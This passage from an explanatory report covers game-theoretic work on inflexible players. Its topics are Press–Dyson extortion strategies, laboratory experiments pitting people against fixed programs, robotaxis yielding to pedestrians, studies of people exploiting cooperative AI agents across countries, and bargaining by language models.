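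The effect reverses if a clash does less harm. If two demanding individuals get 3.75 each instead of nothing, demanding is the better strategy until four-fifths of the other species are demanding. From the same starting point, both species become more demanding. The fast species passes four-fifths first, and the slow one then does better by accepting. Whether being faster helps therefore depends on the payoffs and the starting mix.

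Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that one effect can also turn into the other in their model when it includes rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs between the species, or unequal numbers of partners, which are common in nature. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses*, a review of corals and their algae, applies the Red King idea to a slow-evolving host and its faster-evolving partners, but warns that the model may need changing because one coral colony deals with many algal cells.

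A slow species also lacks one of the automaton player's main advantages, since it can't choose its strategy with the other side's reply in mind. It benefits from changing slowly only if selection happens to push both species towards giving way.

### Whether a population keeps its limited players

A rigid player may do well against flexible players and badly against others like itself, so its survival in a population depends on how common it becomes. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, studies this with players who differ in how far they reason about others. Type 0 acts at random, type 1 plays a best response to type 0, type 2 plays a best response to a mixture of types 0 and 1, and so on. Types that earn more than average become more common.

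Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 6 and the one who waits gets 4. If both go or both wait, neither gets anything. A simple driver, called type 1, expects the other to act at random and therefore goes. In one version of Mohlin's model, a more sophisticated type 2 driver can recognize a type 1 driver and respond to what it will do. The type 2 driver therefore waits and gets 4, while the type 1 driver gets 6.

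Two drivers of the same type play a Nash equilibrium in which each goes with probability 0.6, and each averages 2.4. Either type does better when it is rare. A rare type 2 averages 4 among type 1 drivers, and a rare type 1 averages 6 among type 2 drivers. With only these two types, the population settles where 9 out of 13 drivers are type 1. Both types then average about 3.5, so neither can drive out the other.

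Mohlin proves that all types above 0 survive in two-action games of this kind when players can recognize simpler types. This doesn't hold in every game. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. When players can't recognize each other's types, more sophisticated players undercut simpler ones, and evolution leaves only the highest types. Recognition can preserve variety in this game too. Two players who know they are equally sophisticated both claim the minimum, so a player can earn more against an opponent of a different type.

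Mohlin ignores the effort of reasoning, and counting it would favour simpler types further. But his simpler players survive because their predictable behaviour happens to be aggressive in a game where giving way is the best reply to aggression. They are not finite automata with well-designed strategies. The result supports the idea that limited players can survive in a population, but not that being limited is generally an advantage.

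### Players of nearly equal power

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, consider two limited players with almost the same computing power. Each commits in advance to an infinite sequence of actions that eventually repeats, so neither reacts to the other during play. The length of the repeating part measures the player's power.

In matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, one player might repeat heads, tails while the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, every action in the shorter cycle meets every action in the longer one exactly once, so average payoffs depend only on how often each player shows heads and tails. The player with the shorter cycle, who wins when the coins match, could raise its average from ½ to ⅔ by always showing tails. With longer cycles, both players can get closer to an even split of heads and tails, and the possible gain from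 switching shrinks towards zero.

If the cycles have the same length, the two sequences line up the same way forever. The player who wins no more than half the rounds could switch to a cycle that wins all of them, gaining at least ½, so no pair of sequences is stable, however long the cycles are. Li and Deng prove a general version for players whose power grows without limit while the relative difference in their power shrinks to zero. Such players can reach an equilibrium in every two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal.

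Li and Deng interpret a failure to reach equilibrium as a kind of trade, because the players keep adjusting. The analogy is loose, since nobody in the model buys or sells anything and the adjustments happen outside it. Their theorem is about when a stable outcome exists, and it doesn't show that the player with slightly more power earns more.

The result also requires each player to use its full power. If players may choose shorter cycles, matching pennies has no stable outcome at any level of power. The player with the longer cycle can shorten it to the length of its opponent's and then win every round. If it averages ⅔ or less, this gains it at least ⅓. If it averages more than ⅔, its opponent averages less than ⅓ and can gain more than ⅓ by swapping heads and tails in every round.

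## People playing against fixed computer strategies

The optimizer accepts 1.5 points a round from the four-state machine because it maximizes only its own average payoff. A person in the same position might refuse to cooperate, even if that lowered their payoff. The closest test is a laboratory game in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a fixed program. The main experiments of this kind use strategies that Press and Dyson (2012) described in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

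### Taking a fixed multiple of the gains

The idea behind these strategies is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where a player who cooperates always gives up 1 point and gives the other player 3. Suppose a machine cooperates once after every second cooperation by the optimizer and defects in all other rounds. It needs only three states, and it is connected. If the optimizer cooperates in a share $y$ of the rounds, the machine cooperates in a share $y/2$, so the averages are

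$$\text{optimizer: } 1-y+3\cdot\tfrac{y}{2}=1+\tfrac{y}{2},\qquad \text{automaton player: } 1-\tfrac{y}{2}+3y=1+\tfrac{5y}{2}.$$

Permanent defection would give each player 1. Whatever the optimizer does, the automaton player's average payoff exceeds 1 by five times as much as the optimizer's does. The optimizer can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, so its best reply is to cooperate in every round. The optimizer then averages 1.5 and the automaton player 3.5, the same division as with the four-state machine.

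Press and Dyson showed that a player can impose such a relation in every repeated prisoner's dilemma, using only the outcome of the last round and some randomness. If $P$ is the payoff from mutual defection, the extorter's average $s_X$ and its opponent's average $s_Y$ satisfy

$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P),$$

where the extorter chooses the extortion factor $\chi$. Their main example has a factor of 3 and the payoffs that most of this literature uses, which are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The table shows how the extorter works out its chance of cooperating.

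| Last round | Extorter's gain over mutual defection, minus 3 times the opponent's | Extorter's chance of cooperating now | Change from its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column treats cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so a player who cooperated last time and now cooperates with probability 11/13 has changed by −2/13, or −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Each change is exactly 1/26 of the number in the second column, so that column must average zero too. The extorter's average gain therefore equals three times its opponent's. Press and Dyson get the same result from a determinant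 that becomes zero, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies.

Against this extorter, an opponent who always cooperates earns 1.91 and the extorter earns 3.73. A higher extortion factor gives the extorter more and the opponent less. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier in this report, the extorter's payoff approaches 11/3 as the factor grows, which is also the most the automaton player can earn. The opponent's gain from cooperating then shrinks toward zero, as it does against the greediest machines.

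The four-state machine and an extortionate strategy are both fixed rules, and the best reply to either favours the player using it. The extortionate strategy holds the ratio of gains constant against every reply, even from an opponent who has a longer memory or changes strategy every round. The best reply to it is also easier to learn. Against the three-state machine, each cooperation loses the optimizer 1 and returns 1.5 on average, so even occasional cooperation raises the optimizer's score. Against the four-state machine, a player who cooperates at random in fewer than half of the rounds earns less than one who never cooperates. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who adjusted their strategies in small steps towards a higher score. In every run the opponent ended up cooperating fully, though they had no proof that this always happens.

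They also saw how people might spoil the result. If the opponent believes that the extorter could change its strategy, the game resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The opponent may then refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. If the extorter's strategy is fixed, the opponent only loses points by refusing.

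### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students from a first-year biology course in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Players earned 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator earned nothing.

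Two of the programs were extorters, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and the other two were generous. A generous program always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and if the two players fall short of 30 cents a round, the program's shortfall is 3 or 1.5 times the student's. Against all four programs, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. The table compares what each program would have earned if the student had always cooperated with what it did earn.

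| Program | Cents per round if the student always cooperates | Cents per round in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extorter | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild extorter | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Mildly generous | 30 | 23.5 |
| Strongly generous | 30 | 23.7 |

The extorters beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extorters and 68 per cent against generous programs. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Against the extorters, it rose from 30 to 40 per cent, which could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

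When a student cooperated with the strong extorter in ten per cent fewer rounds, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the extorter lost 2.9 cents. The extorter lost more because its rule makes its gains three times its opponent's, and therefore its losses too. The greedier the extorter, the less its opponent loses for each cent the extorter loses. Students could have punished the strongly generous program at the same ratio, but hardly any did, so the low cost alone doesn't explain why they refused to cooperate with the extorter.

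Hilbe and colleagues doubted that students had too little time to work out that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards. More than half of the students said in a questionnaire that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Full cooperation earns a student the most money against either kind of program, but it leads to an equal split with a generous program and the most unequal split with an extorter.

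Habit may also explain part of the gap. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. The generous programs opened with cooperation, while the extorters opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection. A student who mostly copied the opponent's last move would therefore have cooperated with a generous program and ended up in mutual defection with an extorter, without judging fairness at all. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment of this design and casts doubt on the idea that people adapt purely by seeking higher payoffs for themselves.

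### Five hundred rounds against a known program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the students in Germany had lacked time and information. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, they recruited 256 students in China and used the strong extorter and the strongly generous program from the earlier experiment, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some students played about 60 rounds and others about 500. The researchers told half the students that they faced a fixed computer program and the other half only that they faced a fixed opponent. All had pen and paper to record each round.

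| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Which program earned more | Cooperation with the extorter over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extorter (2.94 against 2.26) | Rose |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No trend |
| 500 | No | Generous program | Fell |
| 60 | No | Generous program | No trend |

The bottom row repeats the conditions of the earlier experiment and shows the same result, so the students' countries don't seem to explain the difference between the two studies. Extortion beat generosity only when students both played 500 rounds and knew they faced a program. In that case, cooperation with the extorter rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100.

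The extorter won by keeping more of what cooperation produced. People cooperated with the two programs about equally over the whole game, in 68 and 65 per cent of rounds. The extorter averaged 2.94 points per round, slightly below the 3 that two players who always cooperated would each get. It earned more than 3 only in the last 60 rounds, when it averaged 3.13, still well short of the 3.73 it would have earned against a perfect optimizer.

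People playing against extorters got part of the gain available to them. A student facing the extorter could earn at most 1.91, which is 0.91 more than from mutual defection. In the long game against a known program, the students gained about 0.65, or 71 per cent of the possible gain. In the German experiment, people facing the strong extorter got about 34 per cent of it.

If slow learning had been the main obstacle to cooperation, cooperation should also have risen over the 500 rounds against an opponent who might have been human, but it fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. They also found that students who knew the extorter was a program were more likely to cooperate after it defected.

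However, the students who were told they faced a "fixed computer program" learned both that nobody would enjoy the extra money and that refusing to cooperate couldn't change the opponent's behaviour. Either would be a reason to stop refusing. The students who heard only of a "fixed opponent" may have thought this meant they would keep the same partner. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a person with a fixed strategy like a computer. They add that some students never cooperated more, even after 500 rounds, because they hadn't seen that it would earn them more or didn't want to.

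### Refusal as a strategy

In these experiments the extorter never changed, so refusing couldn't get people a better offer. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, studied the opposite case, in which the extorter adapts and its opponent is fixed. They call a fixed strategy "unbending" if raising the extortion factor lowers the extorter's earnings against it. The extorter then earns the most with a factor of 1, which means an equal split.

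Generous strategies have this property. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, suppose a player always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates a quarter of the time after the opponent defects. The table shows what extorters earn against this forgiving player and against an optimizer who always cooperates.

| Extortion factor | Extorter against the optimizer | Extorter against the forgiving player | Forgiving player |
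|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 2.23 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.2 |

A greedier extorter defects more often, and the forgiving player then cooperates less. The extorter still gets the larger share of the gain, but the gain is much smaller. Chen and Fu found several classes of unbending strategies, including one that an earlier computer search had produced for playing the game well. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extorter with a factor of 2 earns 3.5 against an opponent who always cooperates but only 2 against the strategy from the computer search, which earns 1.5.

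An unbending player gains nothing from an extorter who stays the same. Against a fixed factor of 5, the forgiving player earns 1.2, but it could earn 1.5 by always cooperating. It has to accept this loss until the extorter lowers its factor, so being unbending is itself a commitment, with the same weakness as the optimizer's refusal to learn. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds. If only one player adapts, it is back in Press and Dyson's situation, but Chen and Fu report that even a player who adapts quickly can bring about fairness if it stays somewhat unbending.

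The extorter also has to be a good learner. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) let the extorter use any rule based on its opponent's last move. Against one class of unbending strategies, the extorter always does best by cooperating whenever its opponent last cooperated, if cooperating gives the other player at least 1.62 times what it costs the cooperator. In the game used here, the ratio is 3. But an extorter that improves only in small steps can get stuck defecting permanently against some of these strategies, although it would earn more by cooperating.

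Experiments between people give less reason to expect extorters to back down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports games of 49 rounds in which some players could win a bonus of 10 euros. Those who played like extorters earned less in the game itself than generous players did, because their partners often defected, even at a loss to themselves. Extortion was profitable only with the bonus. The extorters nevertheless cooperated no more readily in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and in one treatment nearly all of them cooperated less. Perhaps the bonus made the punishment worth enduring. Chen and Fu's result doesn't cover players who also want a bonus, because it assumes an extorter who cares only about its payoff from the game.

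Refusal is also harder for people in a weak position. In one treatment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, and 13 of the 29 stronger players became extorters. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for stronger players who didn't extort. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents, instead of the 22.1 they would have got from a fairer player, yet they cooperated in 59 per cent of rounds, while the extorters cooperated in 37 per cent. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff in repeated social dilemmas* that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts just end cooperation.

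### People against programs that learn

People might also refuse to cooperate with an extorter because they don't think about how their actions affect its later behaviour. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) wanted to know whether people would give up some profit at first to teach a program to respond in a way that suited them. They had people play against programs that learn, without telling them which learning rule they faced. Some programs chose the best reply to the person's last action or to the average of all past actions. Others imitated successful actions, repeated whatever had paid well, or used trial and error.

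In the example of the two firms, a person who produces the leader's output of 50 can teach a program that plays the best reply to the last action. The person gives up profit only in the first round, because the program then cuts its own output. An imitating program can't be taught this way. It copies the firm that earned more, which is the one with the larger output, so it raises its own output to 50 and the price falls to 0.

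Dürsch and colleagues found that people often taught the programs in this way and exploited every type of program except the imitator. So many people can plan around an opponent's reactions, at least well enough to beat simple learning rules. It is therefore less likely that most students refused to cooperate with extorters simply because they didn't realize the extorters were reacting to them.

The people also had the better role in this experiment. They could lead and let the program adapt, and those who did earned more money without having to accept a split that favoured the other side. A player facing an extorter has to choose between earning more and refusing an unequal split. People's success against learning programs is therefore good evidence of their skill, but weak evidence that they will adapt when adapting rewards an unfair opponent.

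### How much refusal costs the automaton player

Suppose a person counts every point by which the other player is ahead as a loss of $\alpha$ points. If the person gains 1 by cooperating with an extorter, the extorter gains $\chi$ and moves $\chi-1$ further ahead. The person cooperates only if

$$1>\alpha(\chi-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \chi<1+\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The table shows the most that an extorter could then earn in the prisoner's dilemma used so far.

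| Weight on being behind ($\alpha$) | Highest factor the person accepts | Extorter's highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 3.67 |
| ¼ | 5 | 3.5 |
| ½ | 3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.18 |

Spite reduces the automaton player's gain but doesn't remove it. If the automaton player knew how much inequality its opponent would tolerate, it could stay just below that limit and still earn more than 3. An optimizer known to be somewhat spiteful gets a better offer, just as one known to have a minimum does.

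The automaton player does much worse if it overestimates what people will accept. Suppose half of its opponents care only about their own payoff and the other half have a weight of 1. A factor just under 2 earns almost 3.29 from everyone. A factor of 5 earns 3.5 from the first half and 1 from the second, an average of 2.25, which is less than it would earn by playing tit-for-tat.

An extortion rule with a factor of 5 earns more than tit-for-tat only if fewer than one in five opponents refuse to cooperate, even if all the others cooperate in every round. For the strong extorter in the German experiment, the limit is a little over a quarter, but a third of the students facing extorters refused in the last ten rounds. Such spite is common enough to wipe out the gain when people don't know they face a machine. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it matters much less when people do know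 and have a long time to learn, so the automaton player gains from making it obvious that it is a machine.

The simple model also predicts that a moderate extorter will meet much less resistance than a greedy one, but the German experiment gives little support to this. The mild extorter would have earned over 33 cents a round from students who always cooperated. It actually earned 20.8, hardly more than the strong extorter's 19.2. In the model, a person needs a weight of at least 2 to refuse a factor of 1.5. More likely, the students couldn't tell the factors apart. Both extorters opened with a defection, never cooperated after mutual defection and otherwise acted partly at random, so a student would have needed many rounds of steady cooperation to learn how moderate the mild one was.

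## Predictable AI agents facing people who adapt

The people in the extortion experiments played against fixed programs in a laboratory, and AI agents now play the same role as those programs on public roads and in shops. A developer sets an agent's behaviour through written rules or training before the agent meets anyone, and a stranger in the street can't renegotiate it. The agent is therefore inflexible, at least until its next software update, and people can learn its habits and adapt to them. These are three of the four conditions for useful inflexibility. The fourth is that the fixed strategy is a good one. If that condition matters as much as the theory suggests, predictability should help an agent with a firm strategy and hurt an agent with a yielding one.

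Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a yielding strategy, because no city would license a car that might choose to run somebody over.

### The crossing game

Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross a road without traffic lights as a car approaches. She can step out or wait, and if she steps out, the car can brake or keep going. The payoffs in the table are invented for illustration, with the pedestrian's listed first. The car's payoff represents its passengers' time and its owner's liability.

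| | Car brakes for anyone in the road | Car never brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

If a pedestrian knows that the car always brakes, she gets 1 by stepping out and 0 by waiting. She steps out every time, and the car gets 0 at every crossing. A car that never braked would get 1 at every crossing, but few drivers could make that threat believable, because once somebody is in the road, braking gives the driver 0 and not braking gives −100.

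Human drivers nevertheless get their way at many crossings, because they don't brake with complete certainty. If a driver fails to brake with probability $q$, stepping out is worth

$$(1-q)-1000q,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below 1/1001. A driver who brakes 499 times out of 500 makes stepping out worth about −1, so the pedestrian waits. This driver is almost as considerate as the self-driving car and still gets 1 at every crossing. The rare lapses work as a threat, although the driver never meant to make one. It is the tyranny of the weak in a very simple form, since the less reliable party goes first.

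*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) is one of the first analyses of this kind and models street crossing as a game of Chicken. When a self-driving car replaces the human driver in the model, the pedestrian claims the right to cross and wins. Millard-Ball explained in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that the pedestrian knows the car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. People could then cross wherever they liked, even in the middle of a block. His blog post about the same research, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. He also thinks that self-driving cars could help neighbourhoods become better places for people on foot, so the city may benefit even if cars have to give way.

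*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models how two road users settle who goes first when a self-driving car meets another vehicle at a junction without signs, or a pedestrian on an open road. The two sides move towards the same spot in steps, and at each step both choose between a lower and a higher speed. If they can signal their intentions only through their positions, the best strategy for each side includes some chance of a collision. A car that ruled out collisions completely would lose priority every time.

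In the example, a very small risk is enough to make pedestrians wait, but it is far too large for an operator to accept. Suppose a car deliberately failed to brake once in 500 times, and one pedestrian in a hundred stepped out anyway, perhaps a child or somebody looking at a phone. In a million encounters, 10,000 people would step out and the car would hit 20 of them. The four-state machine avoids this problem because it gains when it punishes, whereas a car that carries out its threat does much worse than one that gives way.

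A self-driving car can deter other drivers more easily. If a driver gains 1 by pushing in without a bump and loses 20 if there is one, pushing in stops being worthwhile once the chance of a bump exceeds 1 in 21. At low speed, ordinary impatience can make that threat believable.

The behavior of a fleet of identical cars is also much easier to learn than that of a city full of human drivers. A pedestrian who gets one driver to stop by staring at him learns little about the next driver. If one robotaxi stops, every other car running the same software will very likely stop too, and people can tell others.

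### Cautious robotaxis and bolder ones

In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver named Rojas says she likes seeing a Waymo, a driverless taxi from Google's parent company, at a stop sign. She goes first even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the car will stop. She reasons the same way as the pedestrian in the table, but one driver's account doesn't show how common the habit is.

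Caution caused other problems too. According to electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), passengers and other road users complained that the cars hesitated too long when merging and sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles. By late 2025 the cars were driving more assertively. Witnesses in Bindley (2025), *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describe two Waymos changing lanes in formation in a tunnel, and another pulling away at a four-way stop alongside the next car instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.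 Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

Waymo explains the change in terms of traffic flow and doesn't mention people taking advantage of the cars. The change still fits the theory, since a designer who can't accept a yielding agent losing its turn all day will make it firmer where that is safe. Most of the new behaviour Bindley describes concerns moments when both sides can still wait, such as joining a lane or pulling away from a stop. One man on a crossing noticed that a Waymo let him pass in front of it but then accelerated immediately, which may have been unpleasant.

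At a junction, a car that starts to move early leaves the other driver with what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid a collision. Waymo's designers seem to have understood the value of moving early before 2025. Ryan Powell, the company's head of design and customer research, explained in a report by Michigan Public (2024) that the cars may nudge forward to show drivers and pedestrians that they are about to turn. But nudging forward is a bluff if the car would brake anyway. The bluff works on people who expect the car to behave like an ordinary driver. Rojas doesn't expect that, so he would go.

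Crash records give some idea of the risks of caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which somebody was hurt or an airbag opened. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including six in which the Waymo was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The Waymos' own mistakes were almost always due to excessive caution. One had stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error, and a driver trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. In a separate crash, an SUV cut a Waymo off and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

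Most of this is inattention by other drivers, though, and hardly evidence of exploitation. The same article gives Waymo's own estimate that its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer that injure pedestrians. If these figures are roughly right, yielding delays the cars and leads to occasional rear-end collisions, but it protects many people. More assertive driving might reduce that safety advantage. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but these alone don't show that the bolder driving caused them. None of these reports measures how often people push in front of robotaxis, or whether they do it more than they do to human drivers. Controlled experiments are better evidence on that.

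### Experiments on exploiting cooperative AI

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. Each person played a game once, for money, against either another person or an AI agent, and knew which. The agent cooperated as often as people in the same role had when playing each other. In the first experiments, players learned that the agent's developers meant it to reason much as people do. The researchers also asked players what they expected the other side to do.

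They wanted to separate two reasons people might cooperate less with a machine. People might protect themselves because they expect the machine to be selfish, or take advantage of it because they expect it to cooperate. The table shows the results for four games.

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
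| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. In the first three games, people cooperated less with the AI anyway.

The trust game gives the clearest result. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and none for the first player. By then she knows the first player has trusted her, so she has no need to protect herself. Three-quarters of second players returned the trust when the first player was a person, but only a third did when it was an AI.

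The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Cooperation fell by 13 percentage points in each, but Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would have put both results at or just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. When they repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, the effect reappeared in the trust game but was smaller in Chicken, where people had become more cooperative overall. The researchers partly attribute this to greater caution during the pandemic.

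In the stag hunt, two players who both cooperate get 100 each. Defecting against a cooperator earns only 50 but leaves the cooperator with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the AI would therefore defect, while someone who wanted money would cooperate. People cooperated almost as much with the AI as with a person, so they seem to have exploited it in the other games to earn more money.

Karpus and colleagues also designed a game, called reciprocity, in which the AI's cooperation could only be kindness. The second player can take a safe payoff or pass the decision back to the first player, which risks earning less and cannot earn more. If the second player passes it back, the first player chooses between two stars each and four for herself, with each star worth 50 cents. Among first players who received this kindness, 43 per cent shared the stars when it came from a person and 22 per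 cent when it came from an AI. People who exploited the AI also reported feeling less guilty than people who exploited a person.

An optimizer would have chosen the option with the higher expected payoff in all of these cases, against a person or a machine. In Chicken, each player gets 70 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 20. Defecting therefore pays better whenever the opponent cooperates more than 40 per cent of the time, and people expected about 70 per cent from both kinds of opponent. Most still cooperated with a person. When the opponent was a machine, the share who did what an optimizer would do rose from 31 to 44 per cent in Chicken and from 25 to 66 per cent in the trust game. People are poor optimizers partly because they care about how they treat each other, and they care less about how they treat a machine.

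Predictability may help a firm agent and hurt a yielding one. When people knew they were playing a machine, they cooperated more with an extortionate program in Wang and colleagues' long games, and less with a cooperative agent in *Algorithm exploitation*. In both cases, this knowledge moved people towards the reply that earned them the most. The comparison is only suggestive, because one experiment lasted 500 rounds and the other a single round, and they took place in different countries. The single-round players also had no chance to learn the agent's rule, so they acted on what they already believed about AI.

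### Does it happen everywhere?

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using the same instructions in translation, and compared them with the earlier American players. In the prisoner's dilemma, about 41 per cent of the Japanese players cooperated, whether they faced a person or an AI. In the trust game, 66 per cent of second players returned a person's trust and 56 per cent returned the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

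The country matters a great deal to an agent playing first. Ending the game earns the agent 30 points, while trusting earns 70 if the second player returns the trust and nothing if she doesn't. Trusting is therefore the better choice only if more than three in seven second players, or about 43 per cent, return it.

| Second player | Share who return trust | First player's average from trusting |
|---|---|---|
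| American, facing a person | 75% | 53 |
| American, facing an AI | 34% | 24 |
| Japanese, facing a person | 66% | 46 |
| Japanese, facing an AI | 56% | 39 |

An AI agent built to trust Americans would earn less than one that ended every game at once. If its designer noticed and made it end games at once too, the Americans would also earn less, getting 30 points instead of 70 or 100. The same agent could keep trusting people in Japan.

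Japanese players also felt worse about exploiting the AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, those who had exploited it rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Americans rated their guilt about exploiting a person at 1.5. The difference in guilt may explain the difference in behaviour, but the researchers found only a correlation, and they warn that tracing the difference to Japanese beliefs about whether robots have feelings is speculative.

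When Karpus and colleagues combined the two games, 61 per cent of the relevant players in Japan cooperated with the AI and 69 per cent with a person. They calculated that their sample had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, so the study doesn't show that nobody in Japan exploits AI. They have better evidence that the effect is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although this difference was clear only in the trust game. They also cite work that found people exploiting cooperative agents in Britain, and a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver. They expect that, if the games are a good guide to traffic, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York.

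These experiments may, however, overstate how badly people will treat a robotaxi with passengers. In the Japanese study and its American counterpart, nobody received the points that the AI earned. Karpus and colleagues mention other research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its earnings went to a person. Somebody who cuts off a robotaxi delays the passengers inside, though a pedestrian may not think about them at all.

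### Language models that concede

Language models follow rules less obviously than self-driving cars do. Nobody writes down how a model should bargain, and the same model can make different offers in the same situation. But training can leave a model with strong tendencies, and a person who learns one can profit from it without being able to predict every offer.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with two language models and with purpose-built Bayesian agents, programs that estimate what the other players want and revise the estimate after every reply. All played the same trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each of two, three or four colours. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value drawn at random between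 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns proposing trades until each has made three proposals. The other two accept or refuse at the same time, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to trade. People received a bonus equal to the gain in the value of their chips in one of the two games they played.

The researchers measured how much of the greatest possible joint gain each group achieved.

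| Players | Share of the greatest joint gain | Style of bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they give; offers often refused |
| People | 54–69% | Offer roughly as many chips as they ask for |
| GPT-4o | Similar to people | Often offers more chips than it asks for; offers usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Also generous |

The Bayesian agents did best although the other players turned down many of their offers. Each group contained only one kind of player, and the figures are group totals. They show that three Bayesian agents dealing with each other complete more of the available trades, but not that aggressive agents gain at the expense of softer ones.

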